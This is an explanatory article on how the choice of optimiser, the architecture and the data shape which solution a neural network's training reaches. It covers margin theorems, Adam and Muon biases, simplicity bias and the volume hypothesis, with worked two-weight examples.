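# How training shapes the algorithms neural networks learn

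## How training picks one solution among many

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training is the search for weights that give the right outputs on a set of examples. Usually, many different settings of the weights fit the examples equally well, and a training run ends at one of them. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some of these solutions rather than others without an explicit penalty that favours them.

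### The vocabulary of training

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. For a network that outputs numbers, a common choice is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights that gives zero error on the training data.

The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A short enough step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step, and a learning-rate schedule sets how that length changes during training. Computing the gradient over all the data at every step takes too much computation for large problems, so most training uses a batch, a random sample of examples, and draws a new one for each step. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of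 training.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a recent language model of the same name, describes training on 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image data) in batches of 100.6 million, which works out at roughly 450,000 steps. The developers lowered the learning rate between the 28-trillionth and 40-trillionth tokens, then held it at 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ to the end.

### Five update rules

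An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Below, w stands for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate. The arrow means "becomes".

- Gradient descent: w ← w − η·g. Every weight moves against its own slope, which comes from the whole training set.
- Stochastic gradient descent (SGD): w ← w − η·g_batch. The step is the same, except that the gradient comes from one random batch.
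- SGD with momentum: w ← w − η·g_batch + β·(w − w_previous). Each step also repeats a fraction β of the step before it, so that movement builds up in directions where successive gradients agree.
- Adam: w ← w − η·m/√v. Here m is a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square, and dividing one by the root of the other gives every weight a step of similar size.
- Muon: W ← W − η·UVᵀ. For a whole matrix of weights W, Muon replaces the update matrix by one whose non-zero singular values are all 1.

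*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) recommends default settings that make each new m 90% old average and 10% new gradient, while v changes a hundred times more slowly. (The full rule also corrects both averages for starting at zero and adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If every gradient became a thousand times larger, m and √v would grow by the same factor, so the step would stay the same. A weight whose slope keeps the same sign moves by about η per step, whether the slope is steep or gentle. A weight whose slope changes sign from batch to batch moves less, because gradients of opposite sign cancel in m.

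Without the averaging, m/√v reduces to g/√g², which is the sign of the gradient g, either +1 or −1 for each weight. This simplified Adam is known as sign descent. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) uses it to compare Adam with other optimisers. Sign descent is also simple enough to follow by hand.

Muon works on matrices because most of a network's weights come in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Any matrix can be split into separate directions with different strengths, called singular values. For the gradient with momentum, G, this split is G = USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S holds the strengths. Muon drops S. If G has two directions with strengths 10 and 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights a hundred times further along the first than the second, while Muon moves them equally far along both.

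Muon aims to set every singular value of the update matrix to 1, as Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) describe in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. Computing the singular value decomposition exactly at every step would take too long, so Muon uses an approximation, the Newton–Schulz iteration, which PyTorch's *Muon* repeats five times by default. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), singular values that start small enough never reach 1 under this approximation.

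Muon also skips any weights that do not form a matrix, so it runs alongside a second optimiser, usually AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used Muon for most of the network and AdamW for the rest, such as the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) lists Kimi-K2 and GLM-4.5 among large models trained with Muon.

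### Two weights and one equation

The smallest case in which the optimiser matters has two weights and one training example. The model multiplies its two inputs by w1 and w2 and adds the results. The example has the input (1, 2) and the right answer 5, so a perfect fit requires

w1 + 2·w2 = 5.

One equation cannot determine two unknowns. The pairs (5, 0), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3) all satisfy it, as does every point on the line through them. If the loss is half the squared error, it is zero at all these points.

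If the weights start at (0, 0), the output is 0, which is 5 too low. The gradient is the error times the input, −5·(1, 2) = (−5, −10), so with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves the weights to (0.5, 1). The output is now 2.5, half as far from the target. The error halves again at each later step, as the weights move to (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and so on towards (1, 2). Every gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line from zero through (1, 2), which crosses the line of solutions only at (1, 2).

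Sign descent starts from the same place with the same gradient, (−5, −10), but uses only the signs. Both weights rise by 0.1, to (0.1, 0.1), and keep rising together. After sixteen steps they are at (1.6, 1.6), where the output is 4.8. A seventeenth step would raise the output to 5.1, past the target of 5, so the learning rate has to shrink for the weights to settle at (5/3, 5/3). The full version of Adam reaches the same point. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that if a linear problem like this one has a solution whose weights are all equal in size and have the signs of the first step, Adam started from zero reaches that solution. AdaGrad and RMSProp, two older methods that also divide by the size of past gradients, reach it too.

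| Optimiser, started from zero | Final weights | Output for (1, 2) | Output for (2, 4) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 5 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 10 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Both models have zero training error, yet for the input (1, 0) one predicts 1 and the other 1.67. Nothing in the data favours either answer. (Muon would side with gradient descent here. The two weights form a matrix with a single row, which has only one singular value, so there is nothing to even out.)

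The result for gradient descent also holds with more than two weights. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that in any linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent that reaches zero error stops at the solution nearest its starting point. Step size and batch size don't change which solution it reaches, and neither does momentum if training starts from zero. A different starting point can lead to a different solution. From (3, 0), gradient descent again moves along (1, 2), but it ends at (3.4, 0.8) and predicts 3.4 for the input (1, 0).

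"Nearest" here means nearest in straight-line distance, but optimisers differ in how they measure distance. Bernstein and Newhouse describe each one as taking the step that best trades a lower loss against the step's length, by its own measure of length. Gradient descent uses ordinary length, while sign descent uses the largest change to any single weight. Muon's idealised step, UVᵀ, follows from measuring a matrix by its largest singular value. In the example, each solution is the smallest by its own optimiser's measure. Gradient descent's solution, (1, 2), has an ordinary length of 2.24, compared with 2.36 for sign descent's solution, (5/3, 5/3). The largest weight in sign descent's solution is 1.67, compared with 2 in gradient descent's.

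Training does not always reach the solution that is nearest by the optimiser's measure of length, so one cannot always infer an optimiser's bias from that measure. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with three weights and a less common measure in which training misses the nearest solution, even with vanishingly small steps. They also ran natural gradient descent, whose measure of length changes as the weights move, on a single example with the input (1, 2), this time with the answer 1. Different step sizes led to different solutions. The bias of some optimisers therefore depends on their settings as well as their formula.

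Neither bias is better in general. Wilson and colleagues built a classification problem in which only one feature of each example carries over to new data. Two other features are the same for every example, and each of the rest appears in only one training example. Adam's sign-like solution gives the useful feature and the two constant ones equal weight, so it labels every new example positive. Gradient descent makes no errors on new data as long as positive examples are not too rare. In response, *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) presents constructed problems where gradient descent instead predicts a single class for everything, while a variant of AdaGrad and, in most instances, Adam do better on unseen data. Which bias helps depends on the pattern that the new data follow, which the training examples alone may not determine.

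### Fit, function and algorithm

Two trained networks can be "the same" in three senses, which people often confuse when they discuss training. They have the same fit if they do equally well on the training data, the same function if they give the same output for every possible input, and the same algorithm if they also compute that output through the same intermediate steps.

The two models in the table fit the training data equally well but compute different functions. Both models output 10 for the input (2, 4), which was not in the training data, because they agree on every multiple of (1, 2). If all the test examples lay on that line, as the training example does, testing would not tell the models apart. They differ only on inputs off the line, such as (1, 0). Such inputs are out-of-distribution, meaning they are drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

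Two networks can compute the same function with different algorithms. On a clock face, for example, 9 + 5 makes 2, and there are 144 pairs of hours to add. One network could store a table of all 144 answers, while another could turn each hour into an angle, add the two angles and read off the result. Their outputs would be identical for every pair, so to learn which method a network used, someone would have to look inside it for the circuit responsible, meaning the part that carries out one identifiable piece of the computation.

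Now suppose that training covered only 100 of the 144 pairs. The table has no answers for the other 44, while the angle method gets them right. Any method that works gives the right answers on inputs like those in training, so the learned algorithm can stay hidden for a long time. It matters in practice because different methods can give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. Dragutinović and colleagues report a case with real optimisers, in which two small networks both fitted the training data completely and differed only on combinations of input and output that training had left out.

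Accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence about which algorithm a network has learned when the test examples resemble the training ones. If two networks behave differently on some input, they compute different functions, but they may still use the same kind of method. For example, the two models in the table both take a weighted sum, with different weights.

### What decides the outcome, and what the weights show

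In the two-weight example, the solution training found depended on the update rule, the starting point and the single training input, which fixed the direction of every gradient. In a real network the architecture matters too, and the order of events during training may as well. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the optimiser's role. In their account, the field took its picture of training from convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a bowl and a better optimiser only reaches the bottom sooner. The loss of a neural network has many minima, and different optimisers can end in different ones. This can happen even with a convex loss, as in the two-weight example, where the lowest points form a whole line. None of this shows how much the optimiser matters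 in a large network compared with the architecture and the data. Some researchers instead try to explain the choice by a property of the solutions themselves, such as flatness, the degree to which small changes to the weights leave the loss low.

Finished weights do not always reveal how training reached them. Sign descent started from (0, 1) raises both weights together and stops at (1, 2), exactly where gradient descent stops when it starts from zero, so the final weights can't show which method produced them. This hardly matters for a model this small, because anyone can see from the weights what it will do with any input, but nobody can read a network with billions of weights that way. Would a record of such a network's training, including saved checkpoints, help explain what it computes, or do the finished weights already contain everything there is to know?

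## The view that the optimiser selects the solution

Some researchers argue that the optimiser strongly influences which solution training finds. The best evidence comes from theorems about classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. In the two-weight example, each optimiser could stop once the model fitted the number 5. Training with the usual classification loss has no such stopping point, which makes it easier to prove which solution each optimiser leads to.

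### Gradient descent and the widest margin

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, as the two-weight model does. It predicts the positive class if the sum is positive and the negative class if the sum is negative. Let z be this sum, with the sign flipped for examples of the negative class, so that z is positive when the classifier is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero.

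Data are linearly separable if some setting of the weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every z, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Gradient descent therefore makes the weights grow without limit, and only their direction, meaning the ratios between them, affects the answers.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction converges to the maximum-margin classifier. The margin is the distance from the boundary between the classes to the nearest training example, and the maximum-margin classifier makes that distance as large as possible. After t steps the weights are

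w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a z of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The result holds from any starting point, as long as the learning rate is below a limit that depends on the data. With squared error, by contrast, a different starting point could lead to a different solution.

Gradient descent maximises the margin, even though the margin does not appear in the loss, because examples nearer the boundary pull harder on the weights. Each example pulls the weights along its own input, with a strength of roughly e^(−z) once z is large, so an example with z = 10 pulls about 400 times as hard as one with z = 16. As the weights grow, so do the gaps between the values of z, until only the examples nearest the boundary have any noticeable pull.

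Suppose the training set has one positive example, (1, 2), and one negative example, (−6, −1). Their values of z are w1 + 2·w2 and 6·w1 + w2. If training starts from zero with a learning rate of 0.1 and adds up the two losses, the first step moves the weights by (0.35, 0.15), mostly because of the large negative example. That example soon has a high z and barely affects the later steps. The third step is about (0.06, 0.06), and later steps turn towards (1, 2), the direction in which the positive example alone would move the weights. This is also the maximum-margin direction.

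The direction of the weights changes much more slowly than the direction of the steps. Soudry and colleagues showed that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the distance to the final direction shrinks only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. In the example, the ratio w2/w1 should end at 2. It is about 1.4 after a thousand steps and 1.7 after a million, by which time the loss has fallen another thousandfold. The new input (3, −2) changes class when the ratio passes 1.5, so the model classifies it as positive after a thousand steps and negative after a million, with no training errors at either point.

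Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a convolutional network on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003. The error rate on held-out images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the network assigns higher probability to its remaining wrong answers, which raises the loss even as the number of mistakes falls.

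### Other optimisers, other margins

The margin of a linear classifier is proportional to the smallest z divided by the length of the weight vector. Measuring that length differently can change which classifier has the largest margin. Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to linear classifiers trained by steepest descent under any measure of length, showing that each method maximises the margin defined by its own measure.

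| Optimiser | The margin divides the smallest z by | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | the ordinary length of the weights | ℓ2 margin |
| Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time | the sum of the weights' absolute values | ℓ1 margin |
| Sign descent, and Adam without its tiny constant | the largest absolute weight | ℓ∞ margin |
| Muon with the exact step UVᵀ | the largest singular value | spectral margin |

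On the two examples above, sign descent raises both weights equally, so their direction is always (1, 1). If no weight may exceed 1, weights of (1, 1) give the nearest example a z of 3, the highest possible. Sign descent also always puts (3, −2) in the positive class, whereas gradient descent eventually puts it in the negative class.

*Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) covers Muon with exact steps on linear problems with several classes. On a single positive example whose input is a matrix with 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, gradient descent ends with diagonal weights in the ratio 2 to 1, while exact Muon makes them equal.

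The table omits Adam's tiny constant because including it changes the theorem. As the loss approaches zero, so do the gradients, and the constant eventually becomes much larger than √v. Adam then divides every weight's step by practically the same number, so it effectively becomes gradient descent with a different learning rate. Earlier proofs that included the constant therefore showed that Adam maximises the ℓ2 margin.

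Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, found the same problem with Muon. In practice, Muon divides the gradient matrix by its size plus a constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, before the Newton–Schulz rounds. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, the singular values entering these rounds are tiny. Each round then multiplies them all by about 3.44, which preserves their proportions instead of evening them out. Wu and colleagues proved that, on separable data with a linear model and small enough steps, practical Muon ends in the same direction as gradient descent. The preference for a large spectral margin returns if the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of training time, although the commonly used polynomial also needs a constant that varies with the gradient.

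The theorems without the constant may describe ordinary training runs better. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, trained small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart. After Adam with default settings had fitted the training data, it first increased the ℓ∞ margin, as sign descent does. It started to trade that margin for the ℓ2 margin only when the loss fell below about 10⁻⁷. Accuracy had stopped changing long before then, and few practical runs would continue to that point.

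### From linear models to networks

Tsilivis and colleagues also extended the margin theorems to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output) and no skip connections (paths that carry a signal past a layer).

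The theorem assumes infinitesimally small steps and applies once the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the optimiser's own margin never decreases. If the direction of the weights converges, its limit meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. These conditions are a local test, like checking that a curve is level, so a point can meet them without having the largest margin. Earlier researchers found cases for gradient descent where such points are not even the best among nearby points.

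*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the analysis to optimisers with momentum, including exact Muon and Adam without its stability constant. It also shows that using Muon for some weights and Adam for others maximises a margin defined by a mixed measure of weight size. The main results require a smooth network, which excludes ordinary ReLU units, and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable rate. The proofs also assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the margin there is positive.

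A larger margin does not always explain why one optimiser generalises better. Tsilivis and colleagues labelled random inputs with a small "teacher" network whose weights were mostly zero, then trained larger networks on those labels. Coordinate descent, which favours solutions with few non-zero weights, produced more networks that did well on new data than gradient descent did. But when they switched from gradient descent to coordinate descent at the moment of perfect training accuracy, performance on new data improved little. In this experiment, the choice of optimiser mattered mostly before the phase that the theorems describe.

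### Low rank from a product of matrices

The bias of gradient descent also depends on how the weights enter the model. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has three known entries, all equal to 1, and one unknown entry. If gradient descent starts from zero and adjusts the four entries directly, the unknown entry stays at 0, because it does not affect the loss.

Now write the matrix as a product UV, and let gradient descent adjust U and V instead. The unknown entry comes from the second row of U and the second column of V, which also help to produce known entries, so it changes during training. From a start very close to zero it ends near 1. The two rows of the matrix are then equal, which gives it rank 1. (The rank counts the non-zero singular values.)

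A product like this is a two-layer linear network, one of the simplest deep models. Soudry and colleagues describe a conjecture from 2017 that gradient descent on such a product finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Such solutions often have low rank. In the example, filling the gap with 1 gives a nuclear norm of 2, while filling it with 0 gives 2.24. The conjecture assumes that training starts infinitesimally close to zero and takes infinitesimally small steps. For an exponential loss on separable data, later work linked gradient descent to the largest margin under the nuclear norm. That result doesn't depend on the starting point, but it needs further assumptions about how training converges.

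A related model, the diagonal linear network, replaces each weight with a product of two numbers, u·v. Training it can favour sparse solutions, in which most weights are zero. In both models the optimiser is still plain gradient descent or SGD and only the way the weights are written has changed, so the solution depends on that choice as well as on the optimiser.

### Reachable functions

An architecture fixes which functions a network could compute with some setting of its weights. Training reaches only some of these functions, and the optimiser helps to determine which. Pascanu and colleagues therefore argue that comparing architectures only by what each can express is misleading.

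Pascanu and colleagues use the example of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In principle these networks are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a computer can. But gradients passed back through many steps often shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control. Gradient descent may then get no usable signal for learning some functions the network could express, so the recurrent networks that training can reach might not be Turing complete. Pascanu and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not identify a function that training cannot reach. Researchers who debate whether transformers, the architecture of most language models, are Turing complete also leave out what training can find.

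They also want researchers to design optimisers for the kind of solution they produce, even at some cost in speed. Their example multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's own size:

w ← w − η·|w|^β·g, with β above 0.

Small weights then move much less than large ones. In the earlier problem, w1 + 2·w2 = 5, with both weights starting at 0.001, gradient descent ends at about (1, 2). With β = 1 and very small steps, the new rule ends at about (0.05, 2.48). The second weight has the larger gradient, so it grows a little faster at first, and its steps get larger as it grows. By the time the output reaches 5, the first weight has hardly moved, and setting it to zero would change the output by only 1%.

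This rule is a new form of an existing method, Powerpropagation, which changes the model instead of the update rule. Powerpropagation replaces each weight with a power of another number, which also slows changes near zero. (Squaring corresponds to β = 1 when steps are very small.) In the original experiments, the trained networks lost little performance when many of their small weights were removed. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary Adam, whose division by past gradients cancels much of the slowing. Pascanu and colleagues argue that their rule would have the same effect as Powerpropagation without computing powers at every pass, but they did not test it separately. In their small experiments with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how weights interact, networks forgot less of their earlier tasks than networks trained with Adam.

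Pascanu and colleagues answer two objections. One is that if rewriting the model can have the same effect as changing the optimiser, researchers could keep the optimiser fixed and work on the model. They do not dispute the equivalence, but reply that some biases are easier to build into an optimiser, and that someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model can change the optimiser but not the architecture. This is a good practical reason to study optimisers, though in giving it they give up any claim that the optimiser's role is separate from the model's.

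The other objection is that people should not build in biases by hand, because a system should learn what it needs from data. The reply is that every training method already has biases, whether or not anyone chose them, so it is better to understand them and use them deliberately. This rules out training without any bias, but it doesn't show that a bias chosen by hand would work better than the ones in current optimisers.

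### How far the theorems reach

The margin theorems apply most fully to linear models. For networks, they require homogeneity, which skip connections and bias terms usually break, and they often describe what happens long after training error reaches zero. Many of the proofs also assume infinitesimally small steps. García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, instead tracked SGD with large, fixed steps, but only for diagonal linear networks with very many weights and normally distributed data.

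Language models are even further from these conditions. The same opening words can be followed by different words, so no setting of the weights predicts all the text with certainty. Developers also usually train on most of the text only once, so training does not continue for long on data the model has already fitted.

Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling*, tested a simple version of this situation. They trained a single layer, modelled on the output layer of a language model, to copy the labels of a fixed teacher, with new examples at every step. The loss curves had different shapes under SGD and Adam, but once the learning rate and batch size were tuned for each amount of data, the best loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of examples under both. Measurements for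 seven optimisers, including Muon, agreed with this rate. The result limits how much the optimiser can matter when fresh data keep arriving. It is less informative about cases where several solutions fit the data, because here every new example favoured the same solution, the teacher's.

Some evidence from more realistic networks suggests that the update rule affects more than speed. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how strongly an Adam-like optimiser divides by past gradients, from not at all to the full square root. When they compared runs at the same training loss in small artificial tasks, differences due to the learning rate largely disappeared, but differences due to the division remained in how the updates were spread across the weights. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, stronger division lowered the loss on most examples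 but could raise it on the hardest ones. These measurements were made during training and do not establish that the networks learned different algorithms.

### Estimating the bias of a real network

Where no theorem applies, researchers can try to measure the bias. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, look for an explicit penalty that would have had the same effect as the training procedure. They assume the trained weights minimise the loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. The loss gradient is known, so they choose a family of penalties and find the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it.

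The two-weight regression problem illustrates the method. After one step, gradient descent was at (0.5, 1), where the loss gradient is (−2.5, −5). A penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights has the gradient (0.5λ, λ) there, so λ = 5 cancels the loss gradient, and training to convergence with that penalty would also give (0.5, 1). After the second step, the matching λ is 1.67. Stopping early therefore acts like a penalty on large weights, and the penalty is weaker the later training stops.

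Rudoler and colleagues recovered this known effect of early stopping, along with penalties they had added to the loss. They then applied the method to deep networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They estimated how dropout's effect as a penalty on squared weights varied with the dropout rate and the architecture.

The estimate depends on choosing a suitable family of penalties, and a close fit can still be wrong. One step of sign descent on the regression problem reaches (0.1, 0.1), where the loss gradient is (−4.7, −9.4). The best squared-weight penalty has λ = 70.5 and accounts for 90% of the squared size of that gradient. But no value of λ would lead training to (0.1, 0.1), because every solution with this penalty is a multiple of (1, 2). Rudoler and colleagues therefore also recommend retraining with the estimated penalty in place of the feature under study,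 to check whether this reproduces the original model.

This method estimates zero penalty at interpolating solutions such as (1, 2) and (5/3, 5/3), because the loss gradient is zero there, even though different optimisers led to them. A second version compares each training update with the loss gradient, so it can detect effects such as that of random batches. Plain gradient descent on the full data follows the loss gradient exactly, so this version also finds no penalty, even though gradient descent from zero reaches (1, 2) rather than another point on the line of solutions.

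## The view that architecture and data select the solution

Other researchers think the optimiser matters much less. In their view, most weight settings that fit a typical dataset compute simple functions that also do well on new data, so almost any training method that fits the data will find one of these settings. The architecture determines how common each function is among the possible weight settings, and the data rule out the functions that do not fit.

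This view is mainly meant to explain why networks generalise at all. A network with far more weights than training examples could fit the examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, point out that networks still generalise when trained with SGD, Adam or even methods that use no gradients. In the experiments they cite, replacing SGD with plain gradient descent changed performance on new data by a few percent at most. They accept that such differences matter in practice, but treat them as a separate question.

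### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map links each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings can produce the same function, and some functions come from far more settings than others.

Consider a network with one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by one weight and then by another, and the network adds the two results. If each of the four weights can be −1, 0 or 1, the weights have 81 possible settings, but the network can compute only five different functions.

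| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33 |
| x | 20 |
| −x | 20 |
| 2x | 4 |
| −2x | 4 |

The network computes 2x only if both units contribute x, but it needs just one unit to compute x. The other unit can then contribute nothing in five ways, because a zero in either of its weights makes the other weight irrelevant. Random weights are therefore more likely to produce functions that need fewer working units.

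Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same effect in a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. If all were equally likely, ten billion random draws of the weights would almost certainly never produce the same function twice, but some functions appeared repeatedly. The researchers estimated that the functions' probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure probabilities far below one in ten billion.

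The common functions were simple ones. The standard measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. No one can compute it in general, so the researchers measured how well a compression method could shorten the list of a function's 128 outputs. With K for this estimate, P(f) for the probability that random weights compute the function f, and constants a and b that depend on the network, they expected

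P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K + b).

Because this is only an upper limit, it shows that complex functions cannot have high probability, but it does not prove that a given architecture favours simple ones. The sampling experiment was necessary to test that.

A preference for simple functions also has to be strong enough to outweigh the much larger number of complex ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many with complexity 100 as with complexity 20. Unless each complex function is less likely by a similar factor, random weights will nearly always produce a complex one.

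Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by weakening the preference. They used networks with a different type of unit, tanh, whose preference for simple functions weakens as the random weights get larger. With a standard deviation setting of 1, the higher probability of each simple function roughly offset the greater number of complex ones, so the networks produced simple and complex functions about equally often. With a setting of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but the networks produced mostly complex functions because there were so many more of them. The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker preference did much worse, and when it was very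 complex, both kinds did badly.

The optimiser was the same throughout, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. However, the training runs also started from the larger weights, and the starting point can affect which solution gradient training reaches. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of the architecture from that of the course of training.

### From random weights to trained networks

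The preference persists among functions that fit the training data. If two functions both fit, discarding every weight setting that doesn't fit leaves the ratio between their probabilities unchanged. It remains uncertain whether an optimiser finds functions in proportion to these probabilities.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues compared the two directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network a million times, from different random starts, to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and recorded how each trained network labelled the same 100 test images. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings, only about one in 10²⁵ has three or fewer mistakes, yet the trained networks averaged 1.88 mistakes. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the runs.

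The researchers estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each labelling. The same few tens of labellings again made up 90% of the total probability, and each labelling's probability under random weights was usually within a factor of ten of its probability under training. The agreement also held for Adam and other optimisers, with small but measurable differences between them. Most runs stopped as soon as the network classified every training example correctly, before the phase that the margin theorems describe. One set of runs with AdaGrad continued for another 64 passes through the data and gave a similar result.

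The estimate for random weights used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that is exact only for random networks with infinitely wide layers. The comparison also treated two networks as the same if they gave the same labels to 100 ordinary test images. Such networks could still differ on unusual inputs, or reach the same labels by different algorithms.

### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the claim that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up most of the space. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, make this precise by measuring volume as probability. One first chooses a distribution for the weights, such as the one used to start training, and then keeps only the weights that fit the data. If "generalising well" means an error below ε on new data, the hypothesis is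 that

P(error on new data < ε | the weights fit the training data) is close to 1.

The formula describes random weights. Applying it to trained networks requires assuming that training reaches different regions roughly in proportion to their volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) distinguish two versions of this assumption. In the strong version, training is equivalent to drawing weights at random in proportion to their starting probability and how well they fit the data. They think this is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent closes in on a minimum much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. In the weaker version, the chance of ending in a basin is proportional to its volume, however the weights are distributed within it.

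In the two-weight problem, w1 + 2·w2 = 5, suppose both weights start at random values from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Gradient descent takes them to the nearest solution, so its end points spread along the line of solutions around (1, 2). Drawing weights from the same distribution and keeping only those that fit almost exactly gives practically the same spread, so even the strong version of the view holds here.

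Sign descent's end points centre on (5/3, 5/3) instead. When σ is 0.1, the two optimisers almost never end near each other. When σ is 10, the random starts affect the end points far more than the optimiser does, so the two sets are hard to tell apart. Whether the optimiser is secondary therefore depends partly on how widely the starting weights vary.

### The guess-and-check argument

If volume determines which solution a network learns, even a crude method like guess and check should generalise. This method draws random weights until it finds a setting that classifies every training example correctly. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that it generalises from a modest number of examples if the target function is common enough among random weights.

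Let p be the probability that a single guess computes the target function. The target fits every possible training set, so the search stops when it reaches the target, if not before. Reaching the target takes 1/p guesses on average. The guesses do not depend on the training data, so one could list them before seeing any examples. The search then amounts to choosing from about 1/p functions, however many the network could compute.

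A function that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of 1/p such functions fits is therefore below (1/p)·e^(−εm). To keep this below a failure rate δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

If p is 2⁻²⁰, the list has about a million functions and ln(1/p) is 13.9. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so m is about 170. This is slightly too low, because the search can take more than 1/p guesses. The bound that Buzaglo and colleagues proved accounts for that and gives about 250.

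The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. If p fell to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the search would never finish in practice, but by the simple formula it would need only about 7,000 examples. This makes guess and check useful as an argument, even though nobody could train a large network with it. Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a close match to Pythia 31M, a small language model, is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

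Buzaglo and colleagues also explain why p can be fairly large in a wide network. Suppose a "teacher" network with 10 inputs and 2 hidden units produced the labels, and the "student" has 100 hidden units. Each weight can take one of 16 values, including zero. The student computes the teacher's function if two of its units copy the teacher's and the other 98 have outgoing weights of zero. That fixes only 120 of its 1,100 weights. The rest, which are the incoming weights of the 98 unused units, can take any value, so p is at least 16⁻¹²⁰. For the same error and confidence as before, the proved bound is about 3,400 examples, compared with about 30,500 for a bound that counts every possible setting of the student's weights.

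The result depends on the data as well as the architecture. If the labels are random, no small teacher produces them, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The bound also weakens as the student gets wider, because each extra unit adds one more weight that has to be zero.

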